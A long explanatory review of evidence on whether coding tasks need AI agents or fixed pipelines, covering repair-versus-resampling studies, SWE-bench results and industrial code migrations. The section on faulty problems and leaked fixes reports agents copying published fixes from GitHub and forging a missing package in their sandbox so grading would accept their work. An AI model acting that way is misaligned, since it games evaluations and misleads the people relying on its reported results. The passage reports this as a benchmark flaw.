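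The data behind *daVinci-Dev*, a training recipe for software models, illustrate both sides. *daVinci-Dev* uses 68.6 billion tokens (word fragments) from changes that developers had already submitted to public projects. Each change was rearranged into the order in which an agent might have worked, with the relevant files first and the edits after. Another 3.1 billion tokens come from recordings of an agent working in repositories, with actual test results and error messages. About 96 per cent of the material was therefore static, as Barak would expect. The recordings were included because nobody can reconstruct from a finished change the errors its developer met while making it.

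The dispute does little to settle how to use an existing model. If Barak is right, a single call and an agent loop draw on nearly all the same intelligence, so the information the loop gathers has to justify its extra cost.

### Fresh attempts against revision

In programming, researchers can measure what that information is worth by comparing two ways of handling a failed program. In self-repair, the scaffold returns the program to the model with the error, as in the shop's pipeline. The alternative is to discard the program and ask the same question again, in case a different attempt passes. The steps are fixed either way, so the comparison measures the value of execution feedback but not the value of letting the model choose its steps.

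*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) separates three beliefs that people tend to accept together: that seeing the failed program helps, that seeing the test result helps further, and that repair works better than fresh attempts with the same amount of output. The third is the one that matters when output is limited. A model that passes after five repairs might also have passed after five fresh attempts.

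Early results were mixed. Brown and colleagues (2024) studied repeated sampling without repair. According to the summary by Dong and Shigida (2026) in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising predictably as the number of samples grew. This is most useful in fields such as coding, where a computer can pick out the correct answer. Olausson and colleagues (2023) had examined repair and called it no silver bullet. According to Arimbur (2026) in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, they found that repair helped GPT-4 a good deal, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse.

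Arimbur repeated the exercise with seven newer models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of short Python problems. Each model had one attempt at each problem and up to four repairs. Repairs raised the share of problems solved by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on the 164 problems of HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on 257 problems from MBPP. Most of the gain came from the first two repairs. Models fixed about 77 per cent of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45 per cent of errors where the program ran but gave a wrong answer.

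Arimbur counted a problem as solved once any attempt had passed, so the total couldn't fall, and the improvement in every model is weaker evidence than it seems. The error messages also came from the same tests that decided the score. However, Arimbur's separate comparison by tokens suggests that repair becomes a better use of the budget as models get more capable.

Small models seem to do better when they start over than when they try to repair a failed program. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, mainly on 378 MBPP problems. Some retries started fresh, some included the failed program with no real diagnosis as a placebo, and some, called self-repair, included both the program and the actual test output. Fresh retries did better than self-repair, perhaps because weak models copy the wrong program they are shown.

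*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the benefit of seeing earlier results depends on the model. The researchers ran four models three times each on 85 Python tasks, allowing five attempts per task. In independent attempts the model saw only the task, while in sequential attempts it also saw its earlier programs and some feedback. The most minimal feedback was one sentence stating that the program had failed the hidden tests. Even this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts, but it changed the rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points.

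One reason is that weaker models often don't use the feedback. Qwen3 Coder Flash returned the same program in 48 per cent of its revisions, while Sonnet never did. On the HumanEval Pro tasks, the gap between the best and worst models was 10.8 points with independent attempts, but 51.7 points when the researchers also showed the models details of failed tests.

These comparisons use equal numbers of attempts, but a later attempt costs more because the model has to reread the earlier ones. The difference seems modest on such short tasks. Summed over the four models, up to four sequential attempts with test details cost 1.06 times as much as up to five independent ones on MBPP Pro and 0.92 times as much on HumanEval Pro, because succeeding earlier makes later attempts unnecessary.

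Feedback can supply information missing from the instructions, as shown most plainly by a task that Yen and colleagues excluded as defective. Its tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`, a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions. Fresh attempts could pass only by guessing the name. The first error message contained it, and Sonnet renamed its function and passed. Qwen3 Coder Flash received the same message and remarked on its fourth attempt that the names didn't match, but it kept the old name in all five attempts. Real repositories also contain many facts that are in the code but not in the request.

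Feedback helps much less when it contains no new information. On a set of specialist reasoning tasks outside programming, independent attempts met 36.5 per cent of the requirements that the first answer had missed. With feedback from a critic who didn't know the marking criteria, the figure was 36.8 per cent, and with feedback from a critic who knew them, it was 73.8 per cent.

Repair doesn't always beat parallel attempts, even with capable models. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, parallel attempts consistently beat sequential ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models, even when the sequential attempts could use errors from running the code. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 30 points from repair in Arimbur's trial, but that figure left out parallel attempts.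 Harder problems may also need a new idea more often than a correction, and a model that rereads its old idea is less likely to find a new one.

Fresh attempts help only if there is a way to recognise a good one. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) compared fresh attempts with step-by-step correction on questions that a model had to translate into Cypher, a database query language. With GPT-4o, a single attempt scored 0.527 on a measure of overlap with the right answer. Three parallel attempts, from which the scaffold took the first that returned any data, scored 0.467, while step-by-step correction with the same budget scored 0.542. The parallel attempts needed a higher randomness setting, which may partly explain their lower score. Checking whether a query returns data is also less reliable than running a program against a good test suite, because a wrong query can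 still return data.

### An agent against repeated single calls

Dong and Shigida let the model choose its steps, not only repair code. They compared three arrangements on 216 Codeforces programming contest problems, all newer than the models. Each arrangement could spend up to two dollars per problem or, in a separate comparison, make up to 50 model calls. The first repeatedly asked the model the same question. The second ran SWE-agent, an agent loop with a terminal in which the model could write, run and debug code. The third split the budget among three shorter agent runs.

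Repeated single calls solved more problems than the agents did at every level of spending, for every model and every level of difficulty. They also solved more when the researchers counted calls instead of dollars. Dong and Shigida used GPT-4.1 to sort the failed agent runs, and attributed 19.3 per cent to slow algorithms and 7.4 per cent to repeatedly trying similar wrong approaches.

Their explanation starts from a formula. If one attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, then a budget *C* buys *C*/*c* attempts, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^(*C*/*c*). The best method for a large budget is therefore the one with the highest value of

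```
−ln(1 − p) / c
```

Suppose a single call costs 5 cents and succeeds one time in ten, while an agent run costs a dollar and succeeds six times in ten. A dollar then buys either twenty calls, with an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, or one agent run, with a 60 per cent chance. If a single call succeeded only one time in a hundred, the twenty calls would have an 18 per cent chance, and the agent would be much better value. In one problem that Dong and Shigida measured closely, the agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls, because its history kept getting longer.

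The result counts against the idea that an agent is always at least as good as a tool-like AI, since the agent here could have written one program and stopped. But it covers only one agent framework and models from 2025. The repeated calls also benefited from an official judge, because any program the judge accepted counted as a success. A company with fifty candidate patches and few tests would still have to choose which patch to use.

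How an agent arranges its own steps also matters. *CHART* (2026) trained two search agents from the same model with a budget of about 25 searches. One searched once per turn and the other about four times per turn. The second answered six more of the 150 questions correctly (4 percentage points) and took 4.4 times fewer turns. Like the programmer who tests 31 versions at once, it gave up some chances to react to results without losing anything.

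Contest problems contain everything the solver needs, so even a single call has a fair chance of solving one. A call about the shop's refund fault has almost no chance if it doesn't include the refund code. When *p* is zero, the formula gives zero no matter how much is spent on more calls. An agent, or the prepared search in a fixed pipeline such as Agentless, has to find the code first.

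## Fixing reported bugs with fixed pipelines and with agents

Researchers have compared fixed pipelines with agents most directly on bugs in real repositories, nearly always using a set of problems called SWE-bench. Each problem comes from a project on GitHub, a website where developers share code. The system receives an issue, which is the report that led developers to make a repair, and the repository as it was before that repair. It must return a patch. Evaluators then run hidden tests on the patched code, which must pass the tests that failed before the developers' repair and still pass those that already passed.

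For the online shop's refund fault, the hidden tests might return one item, then two, then everything, and check each refund.

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 problems, but most comparisons use a smaller selection. SWE-bench Lite has 300 problems, mostly bugs. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 Python projects, selected after human annotators screened out unclear issues and unfair tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public problems in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its solutions often span several files.

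### Agentless, step by step

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether these problems needed an agent at all. They built a fixed pipeline around GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, and never let the model choose what to do next. In outline, the pipeline runs like this:

```
files   = the 3 most suspicious files
parts   = the relevant classes and functions in those files
places  = 4 separate guesses at the lines to edit
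patches = 10 patches for each guess, 40 in all
test    = the most common valid test among 40 attempts to reproduce the bug
answer  = the most common patch among those that do best on the tests
```

To find the files, the scaffold gives the model the issue and an indented list of the repository's folders and file names, without any code. The model lists the files likely to contain the bug. A second search can find relevant files whose names don't suggest a connection to the issue. For this search, the model lists folders that look irrelevant, and the scaffold splits the remaining files into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. The scaffold then finds the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the issue's and adds their files to the model's first list.

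The next call gives the model only a skeleton of the three files, mainly their class and function headers. The model picks the parts worth reading, receives their full code, and marks the places to edit. It makes this last choice four times, in case the first is wrong. For each choice, it receives the marked code with ten extra lines on either side and writes ten patches. A patch quotes the snippet to replace and gives the replacement, so the model doesn't have to rewrite a whole file.

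The pipeline has to choose among 40 patches without access to the hidden tests. It has the model write test programs that should reproduce the bug, runs each on the unrepaired code, and discards any that don't report the bug. It also runs the project's existing tests and asks the model which of them a correct repair might break. It keeps the patches that break the fewest of the remaining existing tests, then narrows these to the ones that pass the new test, unless none do. Finally, it strips comments and spacing from the patches that are left and submits the most common one.

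Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent that Xia and colleagues compared it with. The scores and costs below are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current systems.

| System | Model | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 (agent) | GPT-4o | 30.7% | not published |
| OpenDevin with CodeAct (agent) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 |
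| Moatless (agent) | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent (agent) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |
| Single call with retrieved files | Claude 3 Opus | 4.3% | $0.25 |

Eight closed commercial systems scored higher, up to 43 per cent, although one extended an earlier version of Agentless. Most had no published code or record of their steps, so outsiders could not check how they produced their patches.

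The bottom row shows how weak a single model call was at the time. The scaffold retrieved files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote one patch without testing anything. The model was older than GPT-4o, which explains part of the gap, but GPT-4 did even worse in the same setup, at 2.7 per cent.

Xia and colleagues thought that agents had too many choices. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, and a mistake in an early turn could affect all the later ones. But Agentless had a problem too, because its tests could reject correct patches. It produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 problems, and only 94 of those tests accepted the developers' own repair.

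The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 23.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, 38.4 with AutoCodeRover-v2 and 38.8 with Agentless. It warns that the runs behind such figures don't always use the same settings. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) adds that a system that writes 40 mediocre patches and picks the best can outscore one that carefully refines a single patch. Part of Agentless's lead may therefore come from repeated sampling, which an agent could also use.

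### Putting the repository in the prompt

Agentless still spends most of its steps finding the code. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tried to skip this search by pasting the repository into the prompt. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that could read two million tokens at once, and told it to restate the relevant code, reason about the bug and write a patch.

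The complete repository fitted in the prompt for only 21.2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. When the scaffold removed comments, documentation, tests and files in other languages, the share rose to 85 per cent. For the rest, an earlier model call ranked the files by relevance, using the folder structure and the issue, and the scaffold included as many as would fit. The prompt contained the files that needed editing in 98.8 per cent of cases. The model then wrote eight patches, and the scaffold chose among them with tests and a vote, as in Agentless. The scaffold was therefore a short fixed pipeline, with much less selection than in Agentless before the model saw the code.

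Jiang and colleagues compared it with Agentless and with CodeAct, the agent loop of the open-source project OpenHands (formerly OpenDevin). The figures are percentages of SWE-bench Verified problems solved.

| Model | Agentless | CodeAct agent | Code in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2 | 30.0 | not tried |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.0 | 18.8 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8 | 46.4 | 50.8 |
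| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.2 | 58.0 | 48.6 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not read that much text, so in the last row Gemini 1.5 Pro chose six files and Claude wrote the patches. Jiang and colleagues took the agent's scores with Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro from published reports instead of rerunning the agent.

For three of the four models, letting the model choose its steps worked no better than the pipelines, but with Claude the agent scored nearly ten points higher. However, at least one of the eight patches that Claude wrote from the preselected files was correct for 59.2 per cent of the problems, slightly more than the agent solved. The pipeline scored lower because it often picked the wrong patch. Better tests for selecting patches might therefore have closed the gap without letting the model choose its steps.

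Reading everything cost an average of about $2.60 per problem, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this would fall to about $0.73 if people asked repeatedly about the same code and the provider stored the code in processed form.

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, got a very different result when they allowed only one attempt. For each of 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, they gave the model 64,000 tokens of code, including every file it had to edit. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, solved none of them. As an agent, it solved 31 per cent, and its runs usually stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens.

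The single call did worse even though it didn't have to search, but many of its patches failed because they had wrong line numbers or referred to files that didn't exist. Neither problem requires an agent to fix. Agentless's quote-and-replace format avoids line numbers, and a script can check whether a file exists and call the model again if it doesn't. The experiment shows that a small model benefits from working in short steps with some feedback, but not that the model has to choose the steps.

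*Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026) leaves the same question open for faulty network settings. It found that every model tested repaired more as an agent than from a single prompt, with the largest gains for weaker open models.

### Training for one arrangement

Developers increasingly train models inside the setup in which people will use them, which affects comparisons between agents and single calls. Researchers fine-tuned the two SWE-agent-LM models, for example, for the SWE-agent loop. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports their scores on writing single methods, a different task from repairing a repository. The smaller model did better in the loop, scoring 24.5 with ten steps and 5.9 with a single call. The larger one did better with a single call, scoring 66.6, compared with 39.6 in a ten-step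 loop and 63.5 in a 75-step loop.

Training can also make a small model in a fixed pipeline competitive with a larger agent. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, in one field after another, ending with software repair in the Agentless pipeline. Their model with 14 billion parameters solved 43.1 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, and their 8-billion model solved 37.2 per cent. DeepSWE, a coding agent with 32 billion parameters, solved 42.2 per cent. The 14-billion model reached 53.8 per cent when it could generate more patches and choose among them.

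A pipeline is easier to train because each step is a short question with a checkable answer. An agent may take a hundred steps before a test shows whether any of them helped. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model to play two roles, one that repairs bugs and one that writes tests for them. It produces 40 patches and 40 test files, and the scaffold runs every patch against every valid test file. Patch *i* then receives the score

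```
S_i = (sum over j of FP(i,j)) / (sum over j of F(j))
    + (sum over j of PP(i,j)) / (sum over j of P(j))
```

Here F(j) is the number of tests in file *j* that fail on the unrepaired code, and FP(i,j) is how many of those pass after the scaffold applies patch *i*. P(j) is the number of tests that pass on the unrepaired code, and PP(i,j) is how many of those still pass after the patch. A patch that makes every failing test pass and breaks none of the others scores 2. The scaffold submits the patch with the highest score.

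Kimi-Dev solved 60.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified this way, the best result among pipelines at the time. With only one patch and one test file, it solved 48.0 per cent. Yang and colleagues then trained the model further on 5,000 recordings of agents at work, and it solved 48.6 per cent as an agent in one attempt. For this family of models, the pipeline and the agent scored about the same with one attempt, and the pipeline's higher score came from sampling more patches and tests.

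DeepSeek-R1-0528, a 2025 reasoning model, shows a starker contrast across two studies. Yang and colleagues list it as solving 57.6 per cent of problems in an Agentless-like pipeline with 40 patches and 40 tests. Raju and colleagues ran it as a simple agent, and it solved 30.3 per cent of their sample. That sample covers only a fifth of the problems, with one attempt at each, but the gap is too large for the sample alone to explain.

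### Agents with only a command line

The usual way of presenting a new model has changed since 2024. That year, according to Xia and colleagues, OpenAI used Agentless to show what GPT-4o and its o1 models could do on real repositories. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) calls mini-SWE-agent, a small agent loop, the *de facto* standard for this purpose.

mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines long, according to its developers. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) explains that the model acts only by writing commands for bash, a program that runs typed instructions. The agent has no built-in search, separate step for writing tests or special editing format, so the model does any searching, test writing or editing through bash commands.

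Dan and colleagues ran eleven current systems, all of them agents, on a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro with 642 problems. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent. Kimi K3 solved 97.5 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, and the weakest of the eleven solved 87.2 per cent.

They also ran three models in three different agent scaffolds, which is the newest comparison here that holds the model fixed. One scaffold offered only bash, with a limit of 30 seconds per command, and the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by less than two points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and by 7.5 points for Inkling. Differences between problems explained 32 per cent of the variation in results, while differences between scaffolds explained 0.3 per cent. Token use varied more, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved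 problem in one scaffold as in another.

These results suggest that capable models no longer need much help from an agent scaffold. But the model chose its own steps in all three, so the comparison can't show what difference that makes. The most recent study here that compares a full repair pipeline with an agent on the same model is by Jiang and colleagues from 2025, and the newest model it tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

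### Fixed stages around an agent

Some developers have since put part of the fixed structure back. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) introduced iCAT-Agent, a system that first checks whether the issue names the faulty file, names the faulty function, describes the expected fix and gives enough information to reproduce the bug. If any of this is missing, one agent explores the repository before work begins. Otherwise the system goes straight to two agents that work in parallel, one editing the code and the other testing it.

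The system tells the editing agent whether its patch failed and which statements may have caused the failure, but never shows it the tests. Chen and colleagues separated editing from testing because a single agent can write a weak test and then a patch that satisfies only that test. People decided in advance how to divide the work and what happens after each check, while the model chooses the steps within each role.

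With GPT-5.4 as the model, iCAT-Agent solved 67.4 per cent of the original SWE-Bench Pro and mini-SWE-agent solved 59.1 per cent. Across the models and agents tested on that set, the gains ranged from 6.3 to 18.5 percentage points. iCAT-Agent also cost less on average than a Claude Code setup with several agents, at $1.49 per problem against $2.67.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) went further in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* by prescribing an order of stages. Their system, DeskCheck, must locate the cause of a bug, repair it, compare the patch with a list of requirements and then test it. During the first two stages, the model traces how the code would behave without running it. On one problem, mini-SWE-agent spent 14 steps trying to set up a test, gave up and submitted a patch with a wrong condition. DeskCheck wrote the same patch at first,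 but found the mistake by tracing the patch's behaviour. With the same models, DeskCheck improved on mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code by 6.29 to 10.53 per cent and cost an average of $0.14 more per problem.

Showing an agent how a repository is structured can also save money without improving the results. In *How Should Agents See Code?*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave maps of the repository to Claude Code, for example of which functions call which. On a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, the agent used 17 to 26 per cent fewer tokens with a map, and its success rate was between 44.3 and 50.6 per cent, compared with 49.0 per cent without one.

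The hybrids are evidence against the idea that a model does best when it decides everything. They don't show that a pipeline would be enough, because they all still contain agent loops. iCAT-Agent and DeskCheck were also compared with single runs of simpler agents, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the structure and how much from additional checking.

### Faulty problems and leaked fixes

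All these scores depend on tests that are sometimes wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. The company found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. In July OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro was also broken, according to Dan and colleagues.

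After its own review, the team repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 problems and discarded 89. More than half of the repairs changed only the grading files or a fact about the environment, so the total doesn't mean that two-thirds of the problems were impossible. Other repairs corrected serious faults. In one problem, the instructions were to use a Mac application's folder name if its proper name couldn't be read. Agents did so and returned "Sample.app", but the correct answer in the hidden test was "Sample". No system had solved that problem before the team corrected the instructions, and all five that the team checked solved it afterwards.

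A test like this fails pipelines and agents alike, so it distorts the gap between them less than it distorts either score. Leaked answers are a bigger problem for the comparison, because an agent can go looking for them. Dan and colleagues found that, in the original set-up, a frontier model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the problems it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those. Some agents that couldn't download a required package forged one in their sandbox, and the original grading would have accepted the result. A pipeline like Agentless has no step for copying fixes or forging packages unless someone writes one.

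The 2026 scores on the corrected set are more trustworthy in this respect because the evaluators cut off access to everything except the model and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the repository. They couldn't rule out that a model had memorised the fixes, which were public before its training. Memory could help a pipeline at least as much as an agent. In Agentless, the model picks suspicious files from their names alone, which is much easier if it has seen the repository and the repair.

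### What the bug-fixing results say about need

The comparisons by Jiang and colleagues show that GPT-4o and the two Gemini models did not need an agent for these problems, at least at the success rates CodeAct reached, because a pipeline using the same model did as well or better. Among the older results, those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the strongest evidence that an agent was needed. With that model, a team that required a 55 per cent success rate could have used the agent but neither of the two pipelines. But many other pipelines were not tried, and one of these two had a correct patch available for 59.2 per cent of the problems.

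Nothing comparable exists for the best models of 2026. Dan and colleagues didn't test a pipeline, so the 99.4 per cent result doesn't show that repairing bugs now needs an agent. A useful experiment would run Claude Opus 5 in an updated Agentless, with several rounds of repair and the same budget and access to tests as the agent. The pipeline would probably do far better than earlier ones because the model is far better. It is doubtful that it would reach 99 per cent, though, because a few problems with an unusual build system or a missing package could keep it below that level. An agent can work around such problems as they come up.

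Much of the move to agents is a matter of convenience, because an agent that runs bash commands in a loop needs much less adaptation to a new model or language than a fixed pipeline does. When Jiang and colleagues first ran the Agentless pipeline with Gemini 1.5 Pro, it solved 11 per cent of its tasks, because it couldn't parse many of the model's answers. After they rewrote the parsing, it solved 32 per cent. Agentless also compares patches with a library that reads only Python, so using it on Go or TypeScript would take more programming.

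*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial system that reads research papers and proposes improvements to a product's recommendations. The developers began with a fixed sequence of reading, checking and repair, but new papers often required another coded branch, so they let the model decide what to read and revise. They kept permissions, budgets and the final checks in ordinary code. Programmers' time counts towards the budget in the definition of need, so repeatedly having to add branches can make an agent necessary rather than just more convenient.

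The loop created new problems because the agent sometimes kept reading without proposing anything, or reopened a broad investigation after a small comment from the reviewer. The developers responded by prescribing an order again, requiring the agent to submit a complete proposal first and then deal only with whatever was preventing its approval.

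## Large refactoring by rule-based programs and fixed pipelines

Repairing a bug usually changes a few lines, whereas a large refactoring or migration can change thousands of files. Programmers were automating such large changes with rule-based programs long before language models existed, although people who doubt that tool-like AI is enough often cite these changes as their example. Several companies have since put a model inside a rule-based program to handle the cases that the rules miss.

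### Editing every use of a name

A programmer who renames a function has to change every call to it. Searching for the text is unreliable, because the same letters can appear in a comment, in a longer name or in an unrelated function. A language server, a program that runs alongside the code editor, avoids this problem by parsing the repository and working out which definition each name refers to, much as a compiler does. When the programmer asks for a rename, the server first checks that the name can be changed (a keyword such as `if` can't). It then returns edits for all the affected files, and the editor applies them together.

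*Refactoring made right*, an article by the makers of Amazon's coding agent Kiro, describes an agent that had to rename a JavaScript function without a language server. The function had eight references and three imports across four files. The agent searched for the old name and edited the text, but missed some of the references. The language server changes them all in one operation, and Kiro can now call it as a tool. Kiro's makers chose the example to promote this feature, so it is poor evidence of how often agents fail, but programmers rely on the same rename command every day.

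More complicated changes need a syntax-tree rewriter, a program that parses each file into a tree. A function call, for example, becomes a node with branches for the function and its arguments. The rewriter searches the tree for a pattern, replaces whatever matches, and turns the result back into text. OpenRewrite, an open-source rewriter, also records the type of each expression and the original formatting. The types let a rule change `order.total()` without changing `invoice.total()`. Because the formatting is kept, the new file differs from the old one only where a rule applied.

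Wherever a rule-based program can work out what a name refers to, it finds every use and treats them all the same way. No language model can guarantee that. But the guarantee covers only references written in the code, and the rule itself may still be wrong.

A language server can miss uses of a function when the program looks it up by name while running, which is called reflection. The name may come from a configuration file, which the language server treats as ordinary text. Generated code is also a problem because each build overwrites any changes made to it directly. Google's programmers, for example, describe data in a schema, and a compiler generates the functions for reading and writing each field, so a field called `toy_id` becomes `getToyId` in Java. If a programmer renames only `getToyId`, the next build restores the old name. The programmer has to change the schema, and a language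 server that handles only Java may not connect the schema field to the Java function.

Other changes need judgement even when the program finds the right line. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a toy shop that numbers its toys with 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The first bit shows whether a toy is new, and the code reads it by shifting the number 31 places. When the shop moves to 64-bit numbers, the shift has to be 63, but the old line still compiles. A rule that changed every 31 to 63 would damage unrelated code, so the edit depends on what this 31 is for.

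### How far rules alone can go

Engineers at Uber moved Java tests from version 4 to version 5 of JUnit, the library that runs them, and used rules for nearly all of the work. *How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale* (Mishra and Vejju, 2026) describes a script that applied OpenRewrite's rules and Uber's own, updated the build settings and ran the tests. Another program ran this script on thousands of groups of tests and prepared a proposed change for each group that passed. In four months, Uber migrated over 75,000 test classes and changed about 1.25 million lines of code.

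The script skipped any file with a testing feature that the rules didn't support. After each run, the engineers looked for common build failures, wrote rules for them and ran everything again. If a file's tests failed, they returned it to JUnit 4. They had tried without success to migrate several files at once with generative AI, and afterwards used it only for debugging. Mishra and Vejju's account shows that rules made the edits, although Gergely, in the software engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, lists this among migrations done with AI.

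Rules take more work to write when the cases vary. The music company Spotify has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes into its repositories, most with no human involved, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. Yet one of its scripts, which only updates the versions of outside packages in Java projects, grew to over 20,000 lines because so many projects were unusual in some way. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) adds that few teams had the skill and time to write rules for complicated changes.

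Sometimes the information a rule needs isn't in the file. Slack's *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats* describes the company's move from Enzyme to React Testing Library, which it was completing in 2024. Both libraries test web pages, but Enzyme examines the internals of a page's components and React Testing Library examines the page as it appears to the user. The right replacement for an Enzyme search often depended on the labels in the finished page. Rules converted 45 per cent of the code in the evaluation files, and Claude 2.1 alone converted 40 to 60 per cent.

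Slack then combined the two. Its pipeline ran the old tests, saved the page each one produced, and gave the model these pages and the code the rules had partly converted. It correctly converted 80 per cent of nine selected files. In a wider set of about 2,300 tests, however, only about 500 passed after conversion.

### Google's model inside fixed code

Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, describe a more general pipeline. Google keeps its code in one huge repository with an index of references, so finding the places to change is mostly a job for ordinary programs. In outline, the pipeline works like this:

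```
sites = find_references(name)
remove sites that need no change
for each group of related files in sites:
    edit = model(instructions, files, lines to change)
    build the code and run the tests
    if something fails: return the error to the model and retry
    if an edit passes: send it to an engineer, then to the code's owners
    otherwise: leave the files to an engineer
```

In a fixed pipeline, the model writes edits but never decides which step comes next. Nikolov and colleagues found that letting a model plan the work was often unnecessary and made the system more complex.

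Ziftci and colleagues report the fullest results, for a migration like the one in the toy shop. Google risked running out of 32-bit numbers to identify things such as users and advertising campaigns. For each kind of identifier, a search finds the code that refers to it, then the code that refers to that code, up to five steps away. Simple rules discard irrelevant places. The model gets the whole of each file, with the suspicious lines marked, and makes three attempts.

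The scaffold checks each attempt, starting with the fastest checks. It confirms that the model answered, that it changed more than the spacing and that the file still parses. It then gives the model both versions to judge whether the change was necessary. Only attempts that pass go on to the slow steps of building the code and running the tests. If more than one attempt succeeds, the scaffold picks one at random.

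Three developers migrated 39 identifiers in twelve months, with 595 code changes. The model wrote 36 per cent of these changes on its own, people edited the model's work in another 38 per cent, and people wrote the remaining 26 per cent. The model accounted for 69 per cent of the characters edited. The developers estimated that the system halved the time a migration took, but they hadn't timed their work precisely and had given feedback on the system's design.

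They still chose the identifiers, settled ambiguous cases, made the edits the model got wrong and inspected every change. Nikolov and colleagues report that in most cases a person had to undo something the model had done. The changes then went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. For the two largest migrations, the owners released the new code gradually and watched for side effects without help from the pipeline.

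Another Google migration, from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4, was simpler because the company already had a list of the old test files. Nikolov and colleagues report that the pipeline changed 5,359 files and more than 149,000 lines in three months. About 87 per cent of the model's code went into the repository unchanged. Engineers limited the number of changes each week so that reviewers could keep up.

### Airbnb's pipeline and Asana's agents

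Airbnb also moved its tests off Enzyme, as Slack did, but its pipeline retried more. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, Covey-Brandt describes how each of about 3,500 test files went through fixed stages, in which the model converted the file, got its tests to pass, and then fixed style and type errors. Whenever a check failed, the scaffold sent the model the latest version of the file and the errors. Most simple and medium-difficulty files passed within ten attempts. For harder files, the engineers found that choosing the right related files to include in the prompt, as many as 50, mattered more than perfecting the instructions.

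The first full run completed 75 per cent of the files in four hours. Over the next four days, the engineers repeatedly picked five to ten files with a common problem, changed the prompts or scripts until those files worked, and reran all the remaining files. This brought the total to 97 per cent. They finished the last hundred or so files by hand in another week, starting from the failed conversions. The project took six weeks, compared with an estimated year and a half of engineering time by hand.

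Reaching 97 per cent required engineers to study the failures and decide what to try next, which is much of what an agent would do. The definition of need given earlier requires programmers to finish a pipeline before they see the tasks used to test it, so 75 per cent is a fairer measure of this pipeline. A company that only wants to finish the migration can ignore that requirement and count the four days as part of the work.

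Asana, which makes project-management software, used agents for the same migration in 2026. According to Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026), it ran up to four Codex agents at a time, each in a different directory. Their five-sentence prompt stated the goal, told them to follow existing conventions and start with easy files, and gave them a command for running the tests. The work took about a week and a half of engineering time and cost $12,000 for models and infrastructure. Longer instructions and more elaborate set-ups mostly made the results worse. According to OpenAI's account, an engineer checked on the agents twice a day and reviewed every proposed change.

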